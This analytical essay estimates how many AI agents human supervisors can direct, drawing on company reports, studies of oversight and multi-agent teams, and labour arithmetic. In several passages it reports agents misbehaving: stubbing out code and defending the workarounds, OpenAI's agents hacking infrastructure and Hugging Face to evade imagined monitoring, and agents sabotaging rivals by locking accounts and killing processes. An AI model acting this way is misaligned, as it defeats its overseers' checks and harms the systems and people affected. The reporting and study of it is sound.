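OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) compares the hours worked by agents and people. In mid-August, OpenAI's research organization used 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every workday of human labor, or about 25 hours of agent time per person per day. The average researcher could have had three agents running during office hours, or one running day and night. Before June, agents ran for fewer total hours than people worked.

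Use varies widely within the organization. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. OpenAI reports that more researchers now run four or more agents at once, but its count includes agents that other agents started, so a researcher who gives one instruction can be counted as running five or ten.

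In OpenAI's units, Anthropic's 30,000 agents amount to 90,000 agent-workdays a day. With 3,000 users, that would be 30 agent-workdays per person, ten times OpenAI's ratio. Anthropic's staff might delegate that much more, or the two companies might count agents differently.

Neither company's figure measures how closely people direct the agents. Anthropic rated its AI research and development on a scale from the research institute Epoch AI. Its AI model Claude "leads" 26% of the work, meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. For more than 90% of the work, Claude either leads or does large parts of the task under close human direction. People therefore still closely direct about two-thirds of the work, and nobody can closely direct dozens of agents at once.

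People can't approve every step these agents take. Anthropic analyzed more than a billion agent decisions in August, and at five seconds each, approving them would take about 8,700 people working full time. Instead, a software monitor examines every action before it takes effect. It blocked about one decision in 47,000, or about 21,000 in the month. That is 29 an hour, which a few people on each shift could review. A second system analyzes activity afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review, after which about 50 go to a person.

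This monitoring is meant to catch dangerous behavior. Someone else must still judge whether an agent's code is good or its experiment was worth running. The low blocking rate doesn't show how many harmful actions the monitor missed.

Anthropic reports that people who use Claude Code spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, but this average doesn't show how many sessions they had open at once.

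### One engineer and 64 agents

Sumner's account of translating Bun is much more detailed. It comes from an interested party, since Anthropic owns Bun and Sumner used a model that Anthropic had not yet released.

The original program had 535,496 lines of Zig code in 1,448 files. Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate each pattern in the code into Rust, and Claude wrote the conclusions into a guide for the other agents. Sumner then ran a trial on three files. For each file, one agent translated the code, two others looked for faults, and another corrected them. Agents later worked through the compiler errors and failing tests in similar loops.

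At the peak, four of these workflows ran at once with 16 agents in each. Sumner had 64 agents running but only four workflows to monitor, much as the commander of a hundred robots had six groups. Sumner used about 50 workflows over the eleven days.

Two minutes into the full run, agents sharing one copy of the code began setting aside or discarding each other's unfinished changes. Sumner had Claude add a rule against the commands that caused this. Later, agents got the code to compile by replacing difficult functions with empty stand-ins, and wrote long comments defending their workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the problem stopped within a few hours. One edit was enough each time because all the agents were doing the same kind of work. It wouldn't be enough for 64 agents doing unrelated jobs.

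Sumner spent most of the eleven days monitoring the workflows. The finished change added more than a million lines, and reading all of them in eleven ten-hour days would have required a pace of about 150 lines a minute. Sumner read a lot of the code next to the original and checked that the reviewing agents were catching discrepancies.

According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, agents wrote the Rust translation of Bun in about two days. Most of the remaining time was spent getting the code to compile and pass the tests, and cleaning it up. After the first full test run, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 in two days, and eventually to none.

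The tests still missed some errors. Sumner lists 19 known regressions (things that used to work and then didn't), all since fixed. One came from a line that looks almost the same in Zig and Rust. Zig runs a certain kind of check in every version of the program, but Rust leaves the equivalent check out of the released version. The translated code performed a necessary step inside that check, so the feature worked in the developers' version but failed for some users, even though two reviewing agents had examined every line.

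The computing would have cost about $165,000 at public prices. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the program well would have needed about a year. That is about 690 working days in total, compared with 11, or a ratio of roughly 60 to one. But the comparison is hypothetical, because Sumner also says the team would never have done the job by hand. It also leaves out work after the merge, which included 11 rounds of security review. And the project had a finished original to copy, which few jobs have.

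There is some outside evidence that the result works. Sumner wrote that Claude Code had been running on the Rust version of Bun since June. Willison (2026) supported this claim by checking his own copy of Claude Code, where he found the version number of a Bun version that had not been fully released.

### What takes up the supervisor's time

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers and found at least four kinds of supervision. Developers set limits before they give an agent any instructions, agree on a plan with it, watch while it works, and review the result. Earlier research had concentrated on the last two.

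Planning and reviewing take time even when the agent never asks for help. Suppose an agent takes an hour per task. The developer spends five minutes on the plan and ten on the review, and every second task needs a ten-minute intervention. The developer then spends an average of 20 minutes per task and can keep three agents busy. If the agents never needed help, the developer could still keep only four busy. Setting limits in advance takes much less time per agent, because one set of rules can cover the whole fleet.

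The developers found agents' code difficult to review, and one shortcut was to treat passing tests as proof that it was correct. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, which cites the study, adds that developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. Dhanorkar and colleagues call this "efficient, not perfect, oversight". In the example above, cutting the review from ten minutes to two would let a person supervise five agents instead of three, although the agents would be no better.

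Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did. The researchers also chose heavy users, and they expect less experienced people to find supervision harder. Interviews of this kind show what supervisors do, but not how long each part takes.

OpenAI found that, over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. The company produced this figure itself and used an AI system to judge which tasks succeeded. The figure leaves out failed tasks, which presumably also took up supervisors' time, and OpenAI doesn't report how long the interventions lasted.

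If a task would take a person six hours, and instructing, correcting and checking the agent takes half an hour, the supervisor gets twelve times as much done as someone working alone. But a supervisor with 30 such tasks in progress can expect to step in on more than 15 of them, some more than once.

Agents at OpenAI have also reduced the workload of people who supervise nobody. Researchers used to take problems with their experiments to other teams, several of which held regular office hours. Fewer people now attend, and one team has stopped holding them. In Garicano's terms, the researchers have become workers who solve more problems alone, which leaves their former helpers time for other work.

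Supervising agents can also make a person worse at supervising them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* describes "approval fatigue", in which users who must repeatedly approve an agent's requests stop paying close attention to them. A supervisor in this state approves more requests an hour, so the span of control looks wider. The paper also revives Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less able the operator is to step in when it fails. If so, the helping cost could rise over the years even as the agents improve.

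The paper recommends rotating supervisors and training them to recognize fatigue, both of which would leave them less time for the agents. Its evidence comes largely from other kinds of automation and from self-reports, so it doesn't show whether fatigue becomes a problem at four agents or at forty. OpenAI's post has figures on spending, runtime and success but none on fatigue.

### Eight times as much code

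Human code review has also become the bottleneck at Anthropic, according to the news site The Decoder. By Anthropic's count, its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did in 2021–2024.

Kwa (2026), of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, calculates that coding agents alone more than double a researcher's total output if the code they produce is as good and as concise as earlier code. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion. Agents may well write longer code than people do, or code that nobody would have bothered to write before, which would make the gain smaller.

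METR later studied Anthropic directly, using internal data and staff interviews. It concluded that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of the conclusions but wrote that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. Anthropic redacted much of the report, which makes it harder for others to check.

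This comparison covers only one year, and a company's progress also depends on its computing power, so the doubling doesn't measure what supervised agents contribute. But a firm that estimated its supervisors' productivity from lines of code would probably greatly overestimate it.

### Does task length measure time unattended?

The fan-out formula uses the time an agent can run before somebody must attend to it. METR's time horizon is a different measure, the length of task that a model completes half of the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. METR hired programmers and timed them on the tasks, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. One task took them about eight hours. GPT-2 could complete tasks that take a person about two seconds, and GPT-5 could complete tasks that take around three hours.

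Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR found Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview "could work for" at least 16 hours. The 16 hours are the time a person would need for the tasks, not the model's running time, which may be much shorter.

Suppose an agent takes 20 minutes to do a task that would take a person four hours, and the supervisor needs ten minutes to check it and assign the next one. Fan-out is 20/10 + 1, or 3. If a better model does eight-hour tasks in the same 20 minutes, and checking still takes ten, fan-out is still 3, but the supervisor gets twice as much work done. So a longer time horizon mainly increases the work done per supervisor decision and need not increase the number of agents. The gain would be smaller if longer tasks took longer to check, as they probably do.

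Anthropic has a more direct measure from Claude Code, the time Claude works before stopping. In the longest-running sessions, this rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months. If each agent worked alone for 45 minutes and then needed five minutes of a person's attention, fan-out would be ten, but most sessions are shorter than these. The time rose smoothly, without jumping when new models came out, so Anthropic suspects that the models could already do more alone than they do in practice. Olsen and Wood saw the same thing with robots, whose operators gave them shorter errands than they could have managed.

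The time horizon is also a poor guide because half of the attempts at tasks of that length fail. A supervisor usually wants a much higher success rate, which means assigning shorter tasks. The table shows how much shorter they must be for a model with a 16-hour horizon, assuming the chance of failure is the same in every hour's worth of work. Real success rates may not fall so evenly, so the figures are only illustrative.

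| Success rate the supervisor needs | Longest suitable task, in human working time |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 80% | about 5 hours |
| 95% | about 70 minutes |
| 99% | about 14 minutes |

METR also publishes horizons for 80% success. Reid and colleagues use these, arguing that in many settings success on repeated attempts matters more than what a model can do at its best.

The success rate an agent needs depends on how easily somebody can spot its failures. If a test catches every failure, 50% may be enough, because the agent can retry until it succeeds, which takes two attempts on average and uses only computing time. Retrying works only if the failures are random, since an agent that always fails at a certain kind of task will fail again. If no test exists, the supervisor has to inspect every result to find the failures.

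### A fleet that nobody was watching closely enough

By 20 July 2026, OpenAI had discovered that its agents had compromised the company's research infrastructure. Ghaffary reported that they had also hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 26 August, METR published an independent investigation of how the agents behaved, reasoned and collaborated in the incident.

Agents that work together can produce more than anyone has time to read. If a thousand agents each sent one message an hour, reading them all at one a minute would take 17 people. Reading only a sample takes less time, but a supervisor who judges each agent on its own task can easily miss what several are doing together. Anthropic says it monitors for behavior that develops gradually across several agents.

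Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, describes overseeing agents as a problem of allocating attention, whereas overseeing ordinary software meant giving commands. A company can start as many agents as its computers can run, even if its people don't have enough attention to oversee them.

OpenAI responded by cutting back on training until supervision improved. It temporarily shut down the service it used for training and brought it back with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release while it extended its monitoring. The computing power used for this kind of training fell sharply while teams adapted.

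## Can AI systems do the work of middle managers?

In most of the arrangements so far, a person answers whatever the agents can't settle. An AI system could answer first and pass on only the requests it can't settle either. If AI may supervise AI this way, human time constrains only the top layer.

Suppose one person directs ten AI supervisors, and each supervisor directs 50 agents, 500 in all. Each agent takes an hour per task and solves 80% of its tasks alone, so the agents send up 100 requests for help an hour. A person needs three minutes to answer a request and can answer 20 an hour, so without the AI supervisors the agents would need five people. If the supervisors settle 90% of the requests, only ten an hour reach the person, who spends half of each hour answering them.

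| Share of requests the AI supervisors settle | Agents one person can direct |
|---|---|
| None | 100 |
| 50% | 200 |
| 90% | 1,000 |
| 99% | 10,000 |

In Garicano's formula, the AI layer in the third row raises *z*, the share of problems that never reach a person, from 80% to 98%. The number of direct subordinates doesn't affect the result. A person who put an eleventh AI above the other ten would have only one direct subordinate, but would still get ten requests an hour if that AI only relayed messages. The requests that reach the person are probably the hard ones, and if each took 12 minutes, the 1,000 agents in the third row would fall to 250.

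The case in the top row is possible, and it explains why no firm in Ide and Talamàs's model uses AI in both layers. An AI supervisor is useful only if it knows more than its agents or does something the model leaves out, such as dividing up the work or catching mistakes.

*Can AI Models Direct Each Other?* (2026) tested the value of a more knowledgeable manager on 200 software repairs. A strong, expensive model planned each repair and reviewed the work of a weak, cheap one. Together they solved 62% of the tasks, against 60% for the strong model alone (a difference of four tasks), and used far less of the strong model's time. When a weak model managed another weak model, they solved 42% of the tasks, against 44% for the weak model alone. These differences are small, but they fit the theory.

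### Does a coordinating agent improve a team?

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, ran nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six kinds of task, alone and in teams of up to four. In one arrangement, the agents worked separately and the system joined their answers together. In another, a coordinating agent assigned the work and checked the results. All arrangements had the same total computing budget. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed. I calculated some of the figures from the relative changes they report.

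| Task | One agent | Agents working separately | Agents under a coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35 | 55 | 63 |
| Web research | 32 | 21 | 32 |
| Office tasks | 63 | 56 | 62 |
| Software repairs | 52 | 44 | 51 |
| Command-line tasks | 34 | 35 | 28 |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57 | 17 | 28 |

On every task except command-line work, teams with a coordinator did better than agents working separately. Teams whose agents talked directly to each other, without a coordinator, did better still on office tasks, web research and planning. Teams with a coordinator clearly beat a single agent only on financial analysis, where one agent could read company filings while another followed regulatory news. Making a wall in Minecraft takes three steps in a fixed order, but the coordinator had one agent look up the recipe and another check an inventory that every agent could already see,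 and the messages used up the budget. Averaged over all tasks and team designs, teams did 0.3% worse than a single agent.

Kim and colleagues estimate that teams of agents stop being worthwhile once a single agent succeeds at about 45% of the tasks. As models improve, a single agent would exceed that rate on more of today's tasks, although people would presumably then assign harder ones. The study's formula explains only a little over a third of the variation in results, and the AI models it tested date from 2025.

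According to The Decoder's *Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute*, the study similarly found that the apparent advantage of teams comes largely from using more computing, with some exceptions. Teams can have a real advantage when each agent holds a different part of the information. *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (2026) tested four ways for agents to work together on such problems. Two reached 88% and 96% accuracy, compared with 69% and 65% for independent agents with the same budgets. Neither of the other two beat independent agents, and one did far worse.

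Comparing systems on equal budgets is fair for someone paying for computing. But when human attention is scarce and computing is cheap, a team that gives its supervisor one checked result instead of four unchecked ones may be the better choice, even if it uses four times as much computing.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an arrangement like this. Forty-five agents searched 15 open-source programs for security flaws and reviewed each other's findings on a shared forum, and a separate arbiter agent decided which findings were new and valid. The group found 266 flaws, while agents working independently found 21 using about a quarter as much computing. About half of the 266 were in parts of the programs that the independent agents had not been told to search. In the parts that both methods covered, they used a comparable amount of computing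 per flaw. The arbiter's job suits a machine because whether a security flaw exists is a matter of fact.

Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand (2026), in *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams*, had teams of five AI agents write reports about 43 laptops. Each team wrote one report with a manager that could return work up to twice, and one with a manager that could only comment. Reports scored higher for usefulness and clarity when the manager could only comment. When the manager could return work, teams used 51.5% more tokens and their reports had 53% more hedging words such as "may" and "could".

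The first drafts were equally good, so the revisions caused the difference. The difference was small (4.72 against 4.62 out of 5 for usefulness), and the judges were the same five AI models that filled the roles in the teams. Agachan and colleagues conclude that authority helps when the manager can verify the work and does harm otherwise. Their experiment supports only the claim about harm, because both kinds of team got the checkable facts almost entirely right, which left a verifying manager almost nothing to improve. They cite *OrgAgent* (2026) as finding that a company-style hierarchy helps on questions with definite answers.

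### How mistakes spread

Kim and colleagues report that agents working separately amplify errors 17.2 times, and agents under a coordinator 4.4 times. They used records of the agents' runs to estimate how much extra work failures of coordination cause, not how many more wrong answers a team gives. Agents working separately failed at 63% of tasks overall and a single agent at 53%, so the teams failed about 1.2 times as often. Error amplification also didn't predict performance once the analysis controlled for other differences between the teams.

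Agents that talk to each other can spread mistakes. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents shared a message board. According to investigators' findings summarized in *Flag Game* (Pavlova and Tanaka, 2026), a few agents inferred from a research paper that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify certain solutions. The scorer made no such check, but the belief spread through the message board, and the effort to evade the imagined monitoring helped motivate the attack. Some agents expressed ethical hesitation, but this rarely changed what they did. An AI supervisor might have caught the false belief early, or might have passed it to every agent at once.

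Computational social scientist Giordano De Marzo says in ScienceAlert's *1000 AI agents started agreeing without anyone telling them to* that groups of individually well-behaved agents can settle into "stable, collectively misaligned states" simply by conforming to each other.

Copies of one model can also make the same mistake without communicating. In one of Anthropic's tests, 18 of 30 agents that started at the same time chose the same name for their code branch. In another, agents competing for limited computing capacity all used the same tactic of asking repeatedly. The system accepted 117 of their 2.4 million requests.

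AI supervisors are much less useful if they share the blind spots of the agents they check. Suppose the 500 agents finish 500 tasks an hour and get 10% of them wrong without noticing. A supervisor that misses one mistake in five lets 10 wrong results through each hour. A supervisor that is a copy of the agents might share their blind spots and miss four mistakes in five, letting 40 through. A second layer of supervisors that misses the same share of the remaining mistakes would cut the 10 to 2, but the 40 only to 32. An AI layer therefore needs a different model, or a test that doesn't depend on any model's judgment.

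### Where adding agents stops helping

In July 2026, NTT Research's *How Many AI Agents Are Too Many?* announced a study with Harvard. The company's summary, *Can Adding More AI Agents Reduce Performance?*, says that performance peaks at 16 agents and that the system works against itself at 32 or more. These claims are based on a paper by Pavlova and Tanaka, in which agents play a game. Each agent sees only a small piece of a hidden national flag. The agents then talk in random pairs, telling each other which country they suspect, and the score is the share that end up with the right one.

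Small groups often agree on the wrong country because no agent saw a piece that distinguishes the flag from others. Large groups usually include agents that did, but also agents whose piece matches another country's flag, and neither side changes its answer. In one game with the French flag, a group of 16 agents agreed on France, while a group of 64 split between France and Peru, whose flag also has red and white vertical bands.

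Pavlova and Tanaka explain the change with a simple model. In one version, a piece points clearly to the right country 29% of the time and clearly to a rival 16% of the time. A group of four then has a 75% chance of including at least one agent whose piece points clearly to the right country, and a 50% chance of including at least one whose piece points clearly to a rival. In a group of 16, both chances are above 90%. In their model, mixed evidence lowers average accuracy only if undecided agents are also biased in how they interpret what they hear.

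The peak at sixteen comes from groups made up entirely of GPT-4o, an old model, with no coordinator and a single answer to agree on, so it isn't a general limit on team size. Pavlova and Tanaka warn against applying their results to swarms in real use. They also found that when all the agents in a group could see each other's guesses, better instructions on how to weigh those guesses raised accuracy from 54% to 81%.

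Correcting individual agents, however, worked less well in larger groups. When the researchers gave one agent in eight an unmistakable piece of the flag, accuracy rose by about 40% with eight agents but only about 17% with 128. A supervisor who corrects a fixed share of agents may therefore have less influence over what a larger group believes.

Discussion groups can stop improving at even smaller sizes. In *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026), groups of five agents solved logic puzzles about as well as groups of three (0.798 against 0.789, a difference that could easily be due to chance).

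Software projects can use many more agents. In the Microsoft Research paper *Agensh*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that a central coordinator limits a team because it can manage only so many workers, as Garicano argued about human solvers. They removed the coordinator, so agents claim their own tasks, post what they learn in a shared record and merge their work into a common version. Teams of agents had six hours to rebuild large programs without seeing the original code, and hidden tests checked the results.

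| Agents | Tests passed, average of five programs | Tests passed, pandoc only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.3% | 33.9% |
| 8 | 20.7% | – |
| 32 | 26.5% | – |
| 128 | 28.8% | 50.9% |
| 1,024 | – | 55.1% |

Results kept improving, but slowly. With 128 times as many agents, presumably using far more computing, the team passed about 50% more tests. If tests passed grow as a power of the number of agents, the exponent is about 0.08, compared with the 0.85 that economists often use for firms. The comparison is rough, since a pass rate can't exceed 100% and a single project has a limited amount of work to share. These results compare only teams with different numbers of agents, so they don't show that a team with a coordinator would have done worse.

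Some agents took on management jobs anyway. With 128 agents, workers began choosing reviewers with relevant experience and reusing agreed procedures. With 1,024, several specialized in merging other agents' work. Other researchers organize agents through a market, as in the Kempner Institute's *Building an Economy of AI Minds*, or have an AI design a hierarchy of teams to suit the task, as in *Organizational Principles Enable Collective Intelligence in Embodied AI* (2026).

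Anthropic had less success when it asked swarms of 10 to 80 agents to build a fantasy game. Appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference, and all the games were bad. In larger swarms, a smaller share of the agents' finished changes made it into the game, especially with older models. Some newer models avoided conflicts by rarely working on the same files.

These limits apply to agents that work together on one problem. A supervisor whose 500 agents each do a separate job doesn't need them to agree or merge their work, and can add agents until requests and checking take up all of the supervisor's time.

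### The fully automated firm

In January 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in *What fully automated firms will look like* that AI managers would remove the old limits on the size of firms. The essay imagines a company whose workers and managers are all AI systems that can do almost anything a person can. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, can't oversee 200,000 employees, but in this scenario an AI version of him could, because the company could replace its 30,000 middle managers with copies of it. Only computing power would limit the number of copies.

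This would remove most of the proposed limits on firm growth. Kaldor's single coordinator could be in thousands of places at once. The instructions Williamson described would lose little meaning as they passed down the hierarchy, because copies of one model could exchange internal representations directly rather than words. AI employees would have no aims of their own to pursue at the company's expense. The economist Ronald Coase held that firms grow when organizing work internally gets cheaper, so Patel expects much larger firms, but not one that takes over the economy. Firms would still need profits and losses to tell whether their plans worked.

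Patel was "25% sure" that this roughly describes how such firms would work. Since then, Anthropic's experiments have shown the weakness of a company of copies. A copy that reviews another copy's strategy is likely to miss the same flaw the first one missed. A company of 30,000 different managers is slower and less coherent, but some of them will notice the flaw.

Someone must also set the goals. Anthropic gave three agents the same program to translate, each into a different programming language, without telling them about each other. The agents soon sabotaged each other, locking each other's accounts and writing scripts that killed the others' processes. With some models, the agents usually reached a truce, and in many of those cases they asked a person to intervene. Each agent was following its instructions, and only someone with authority over all three could say which language the company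 wanted.

In a footnote, Patel concedes that one conflict of interest would get worse, because the AI managers would know everything about the company while outside shareholders would still know "roughly nothing". A supervisor at the top of a fleet is in a similar position to the shareholders, with much authority and little knowledge. The firm Patel describes would also break a tool restriction, because the AI at the top chooses the strategy.

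Kai-Fu Lee, who runs 01.AI, defends human managers in *AI agents need middle managers too*, a commentary for the Financial Times. He recalls that two scholars predicted in 1958 that computers would eliminate middle management by the 1980s. Google removed its managers in the early 2000s, but its co-founder Larry Page was soon overwhelmed by expense reports and personnel disputes, and the managers returned within months. Lee expects companies to have fewer layers because AI can carry information to the top, but he thinks they will still need managers to direct the agents, answer for the consequences, mentor staff and maintain relationships with partners and customers.

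Agents don't file expense reports or quarrel over promotions, so a firm with few employees wouldn't need managers for the reasons Google did. It would also need less mentoring. Lee's case is stronger where customers want to deal with a person or where somebody must answer for a decision. He offers anecdotes rather than measurements, and he is promoting a book on how companies should adapt.

### Directing the work from summaries

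A person managing ten AI supervisors can't read everything their 500 agents produce. Suppose the person spends 15 minutes of every hour checking five results chosen at random. That is 40 a day out of 4,000. If 2% of the results are wrong, the person will find no errors on almost half of days. Over 20 working days, the checks would find about 16 errors, enough to estimate the agents' error rate, but would miss more than 1,500.

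The other source of information is the AI supervisors' own reports. In Pavlova and Tanaka's game, some groups had a manager that read eight agents' reports but never saw the flag. As manager, GPT-5.4 named the right country 57% of the time and GPT-4o about 48%, so the result depended on how well the manager weighed claims it couldn't check. Reports can also leave out the decisive fact. Anthropic asked groups of four agents to make a choice that depended on facts known to only one member each. With most models, the groups chose correctly 17% to 36% of the time, although one agent with all the facts was nearly always right. Only groups of Anthropic's Mythos 5 model did well, at about 85%.

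Lee's answer is to let executives read the meeting transcripts and documents behind the summary. His company's system, which colleagues call "Boss AI", once found that two teams had spent three months building the same feature. Executives can check a claim against the transcripts and documents, but they still have to suspect that something is wrong, or rely on another AI to flag it.

A human chief executive also works mostly from summaries, and we would normally say they direct the company. But the executive can question middle managers, who will lose their jobs for hiding something, and that threat doesn't apply to AI supervisors. I think a person with AI supervisors still directs the work if they set its goals, make the important decisions, and can inspect or stop any part of it. If they only approve the next step proposed in a summary, the AI supervisors are directing the work.

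Proposals for tool AI differ on whether AI could supervise other AI. Karnofsky's tools leave every action to a person, which rules out both agents and AI supervisors. The Scientist AI of Bengio and colleagues also takes no actions, so it couldn't run a team, but it could do part of a supervisor's job as a guardrail on other people's agents. Aguirre would allow narrow, controllable agents as long as people don't delegate key decisions and the agents' scope has guaranteed limits. An AI supervisor that checks code against tests or answers routine questions could probably meet those conditions. One that decides what 50 agents should work on next might well be making key decisions, and it would need more breadth and autonomy, two of the three properties Aguirre doesn't want combined.

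If a rule requires a person to approve every decision, AI supervisors can prepare cases but not decide them. The time that person has to judge cases still limits how much the fleet can do, however many layers of AI supervisors there are.

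## A calculation: how large a fleet a given workforce can direct

Suppose that every supervisor directs *s* subordinates, whether these are AI agents or people. A fleet of *N* agents then needs *N*/*s* people to direct it, those people need *N*/*s*² managers, and so on up to one person at the top. The total is

$$P = \frac{N}{s} + \frac{N}{s^2} + \dots + 1 = \frac{N-1}{s-1},$$

which is close to *N*/(*s* − 1) for any large fleet. Each person in the organization therefore accounts for about *s* − 1 agents.

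With a span of 10, a thousand agents need 100 supervisors, ten managers above them and one person at the top. That makes 111 people, or about nine agents per person. If the 100 supervisors had nobody above them, there would be ten agents per person. Extra layers of managers can coordinate a larger fleet, but they lower the number of agents per person, from the span *s* with one layer toward *s* − 1 with many.

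The loss is large only when spans are narrow. The share of people who work above the bottom layer is 1/*s*, which is a third at a span of 3, a tenth at 10 and a fortieth at 40.

Managers of people may well have a different span from supervisors of agents. If each supervisor directs *s* agents and each manager directs *m* people, a tall organization has *s*(1 − 1/*m*) agents per person. With 40 agents per supervisor and ten people per manager, that is 36 agents per person. Doubling the managers' span to 20 raises it only to 38, while doubling the supervisors' span to 80 raises it to 72. A company that wants more agents per person should therefore focus on raising the supervisors' span.

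### A billion agents

If one person directs *N* agents with a span of *s*, the number of layers is log *N*/log *s*, rounded up. The same formula appears in *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital*. For a billion agents, that is nine layers at a span of 10 and six at a span of 40.

| | Span of 10 | Span of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| People needed | 111 million | 26 million |
| Of whom directly over agents | 100 million | 25 million |
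| Layers of people | 9 | 6 |
| Share of the top's intentions that reaches the agents, if each step keeps 90% | 39% | 53% |

The last row applies Williamson's loss of control and assumes that one person is in charge of a billion agents, which no economy needs. Suppose instead that 100,000 firms each had 10,000 agents and a span of 10. Each firm would need 1,111 people in four layers. The total would still be 111 million people, but 66% of each chief executive's intentions would survive. With a span of 40 and 1,600 agents per firm, each firm would need 41 people in two layers, and 81% would survive. Dividing the fleet among firms improves control and hardly changes the number of people, since nearly all of them work in the bottom layer.

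These totals cover a single shift. The average workweek on American private payrolls is 34.4 hours, according to The Tribune's *US nonfarm payrolls rise by 165,000 in October* (2026). A week has 168 hours, so it takes about 4.9 people to keep one supervisor's post filled day and night. For a billion agents running around the clock, the 111 million becomes about 540 million and the 26 million about 125 million. A firm can avoid the night shift if its agents can wait until morning for answers, but each agent then sits idle overnight once it has a question.

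### If a person approves every decision

The span in these examples depends on agents making most decisions alone. Suppose instead that a person must approve every decision and needs five minutes for each. One person can approve 96 decisions in an eight-hour day, so an agent that makes 1,000 decisions a day needs more than ten people.

A billion such agents would need about 10.4 billion approvers, more than the number of people alive. If everyone in the world's labor force did nothing but approve, they could keep up with about 365 million agents. Adding managers above the approvers wouldn't raise that number. Requiring two approvals would double the number of approvers needed.

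If ten people give up their own work to approve one agent's decisions, the agent must do the work of more than ten people for the economy to gain anything. At that ratio, even the most capable agents in Sytsma's comparison, each equal to ten workers, fall slightly short.

Approving requests faster or requiring approval for fewer kinds of action changes the result. The table gives the number of agents one person can serve in an eight-hour day.

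| Decisions per agent that need approval each day | 5 minutes each | 30 seconds each | 5 seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 1 | 6 |
| 100 | 1 | 10 | 58 |
| 10 | 10 | 96 | 576 |

Under Aguirre's narrower rule, if one decision in a hundred is key and takes five minutes, the person who approves key decisions has a span of about 10, which is ordinary for a manager. The large spans in the right-hand column assume that each decision takes five seconds, and few people could judge a contract or a program change that quickly.

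At five minutes each, approving the decisions that Anthropic's agents made in August 2026 would have taken about 520,000 people.

### Fleets for three workforces

Labor-force statistics give the number of people who could supervise AI tools. The Tribune reported 7.1 million unemployed Americans in October 2026, an unemployment rate of 4.1%, which implies a labor force of about 173 million. The labor force of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, was 704 million in the third quarter of 2025, according to FRED's *Infra-Annual Labor Statistics* series.

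The International Labour Organization (ILO) projects that 186 million people, or 4.9% of the labor force, will be out of work worldwide in 2026 (Lennon 2026, *Global employment stable but decent jobs in short supply*). That implies a world labor force of about 3.8 billion, consistent with an older ILO estimate of 3.6 billion for 2023 (Gresser 2023, *The world labor force has grown by 37 million workers this year*).

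The spans have to come from evidence about rather different jobs. A low span of three is roughly the number of programming agents that developers ran at once in Microsoft Research's experiment, where nobody had to review the code. Operators in the drone experiment supervised four drones.

Ten is a reasonable middle value, partly because human managers have spans of about that size. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) reports that American employers had 155.5 million wage and salary jobs in May 2025, of which 11.1 million were in management occupations, or one manager for every 13 other employees. The ratio is crude, since some managers direct nobody and many people who direct others are classified under their trade. In construction and extraction, for example, 812,210 of the 6.4 million workers were first-line supervisors, or one for about every seven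 others. Duthu's dozen agents are also close to ten.

A high span of 40 lies between the 23 moving cars per Waymo assistant and the 64 agents that Sumner had running at the peak of the Bun translation. Both had advantages that most supervisors lack, since Waymo's assistants answer short, repetitive questions and Sumner had a million automatic checks.

If a tenth of each labor force supervised agents or managed those who did, the fleets would be as follows.

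| People supervising | Span of 3 | Span of 10 | Span of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 17 million | 35 million | 156 million | 675 million |
| OECD, 70 million | 141 million | 634 million | 2.7 billion |
| World, 380 million | 760 million | 3.4 billion | 14.8 billion |

These figures are again for agents on one shift. If the agents ran around the clock and someone had to be on duty throughout, the American fleet at a span of 10 would be about 32 million.

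A tenth is somewhat more than the 7% of American employees who are managers now. Most of those managers are busy managing people, so many of the agents' supervisors would have to come from other jobs. If all 11.1 million managers left their staff unmanaged and directed only agents, they could run about 100 million at a span of 10.

The world row is the least realistic. Lennon reports that around 2.1 billion people will work in the informal sector this year and nearly 300 million workers live on less than $3 a day. Many of them lack the equipment to direct AI agents, whatever their ability. The OECD row is probably a better guide to what the world could do in the next few years.

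At a span of 10, directing a billion agents would take 64% of the American labor force or 16% of the OECD's. At a span of 40, it would take 15% of the American labor force or under 4% of the OECD's. Whether a billion agents could operate under a tool restriction therefore depends on both the span and how many countries take part.

### Which input matters most

The spans of 3, 10 and 40 each depend on several quantities that can change separately. Suppose an agent finishes one task an hour and refers 20% of its tasks to a supervisor, who spends ten minutes on each request and one minute checking every result. The agent then takes up an average of three minutes of supervision an hour (one for checking and two for requests), so one supervisor can direct 20 agents.

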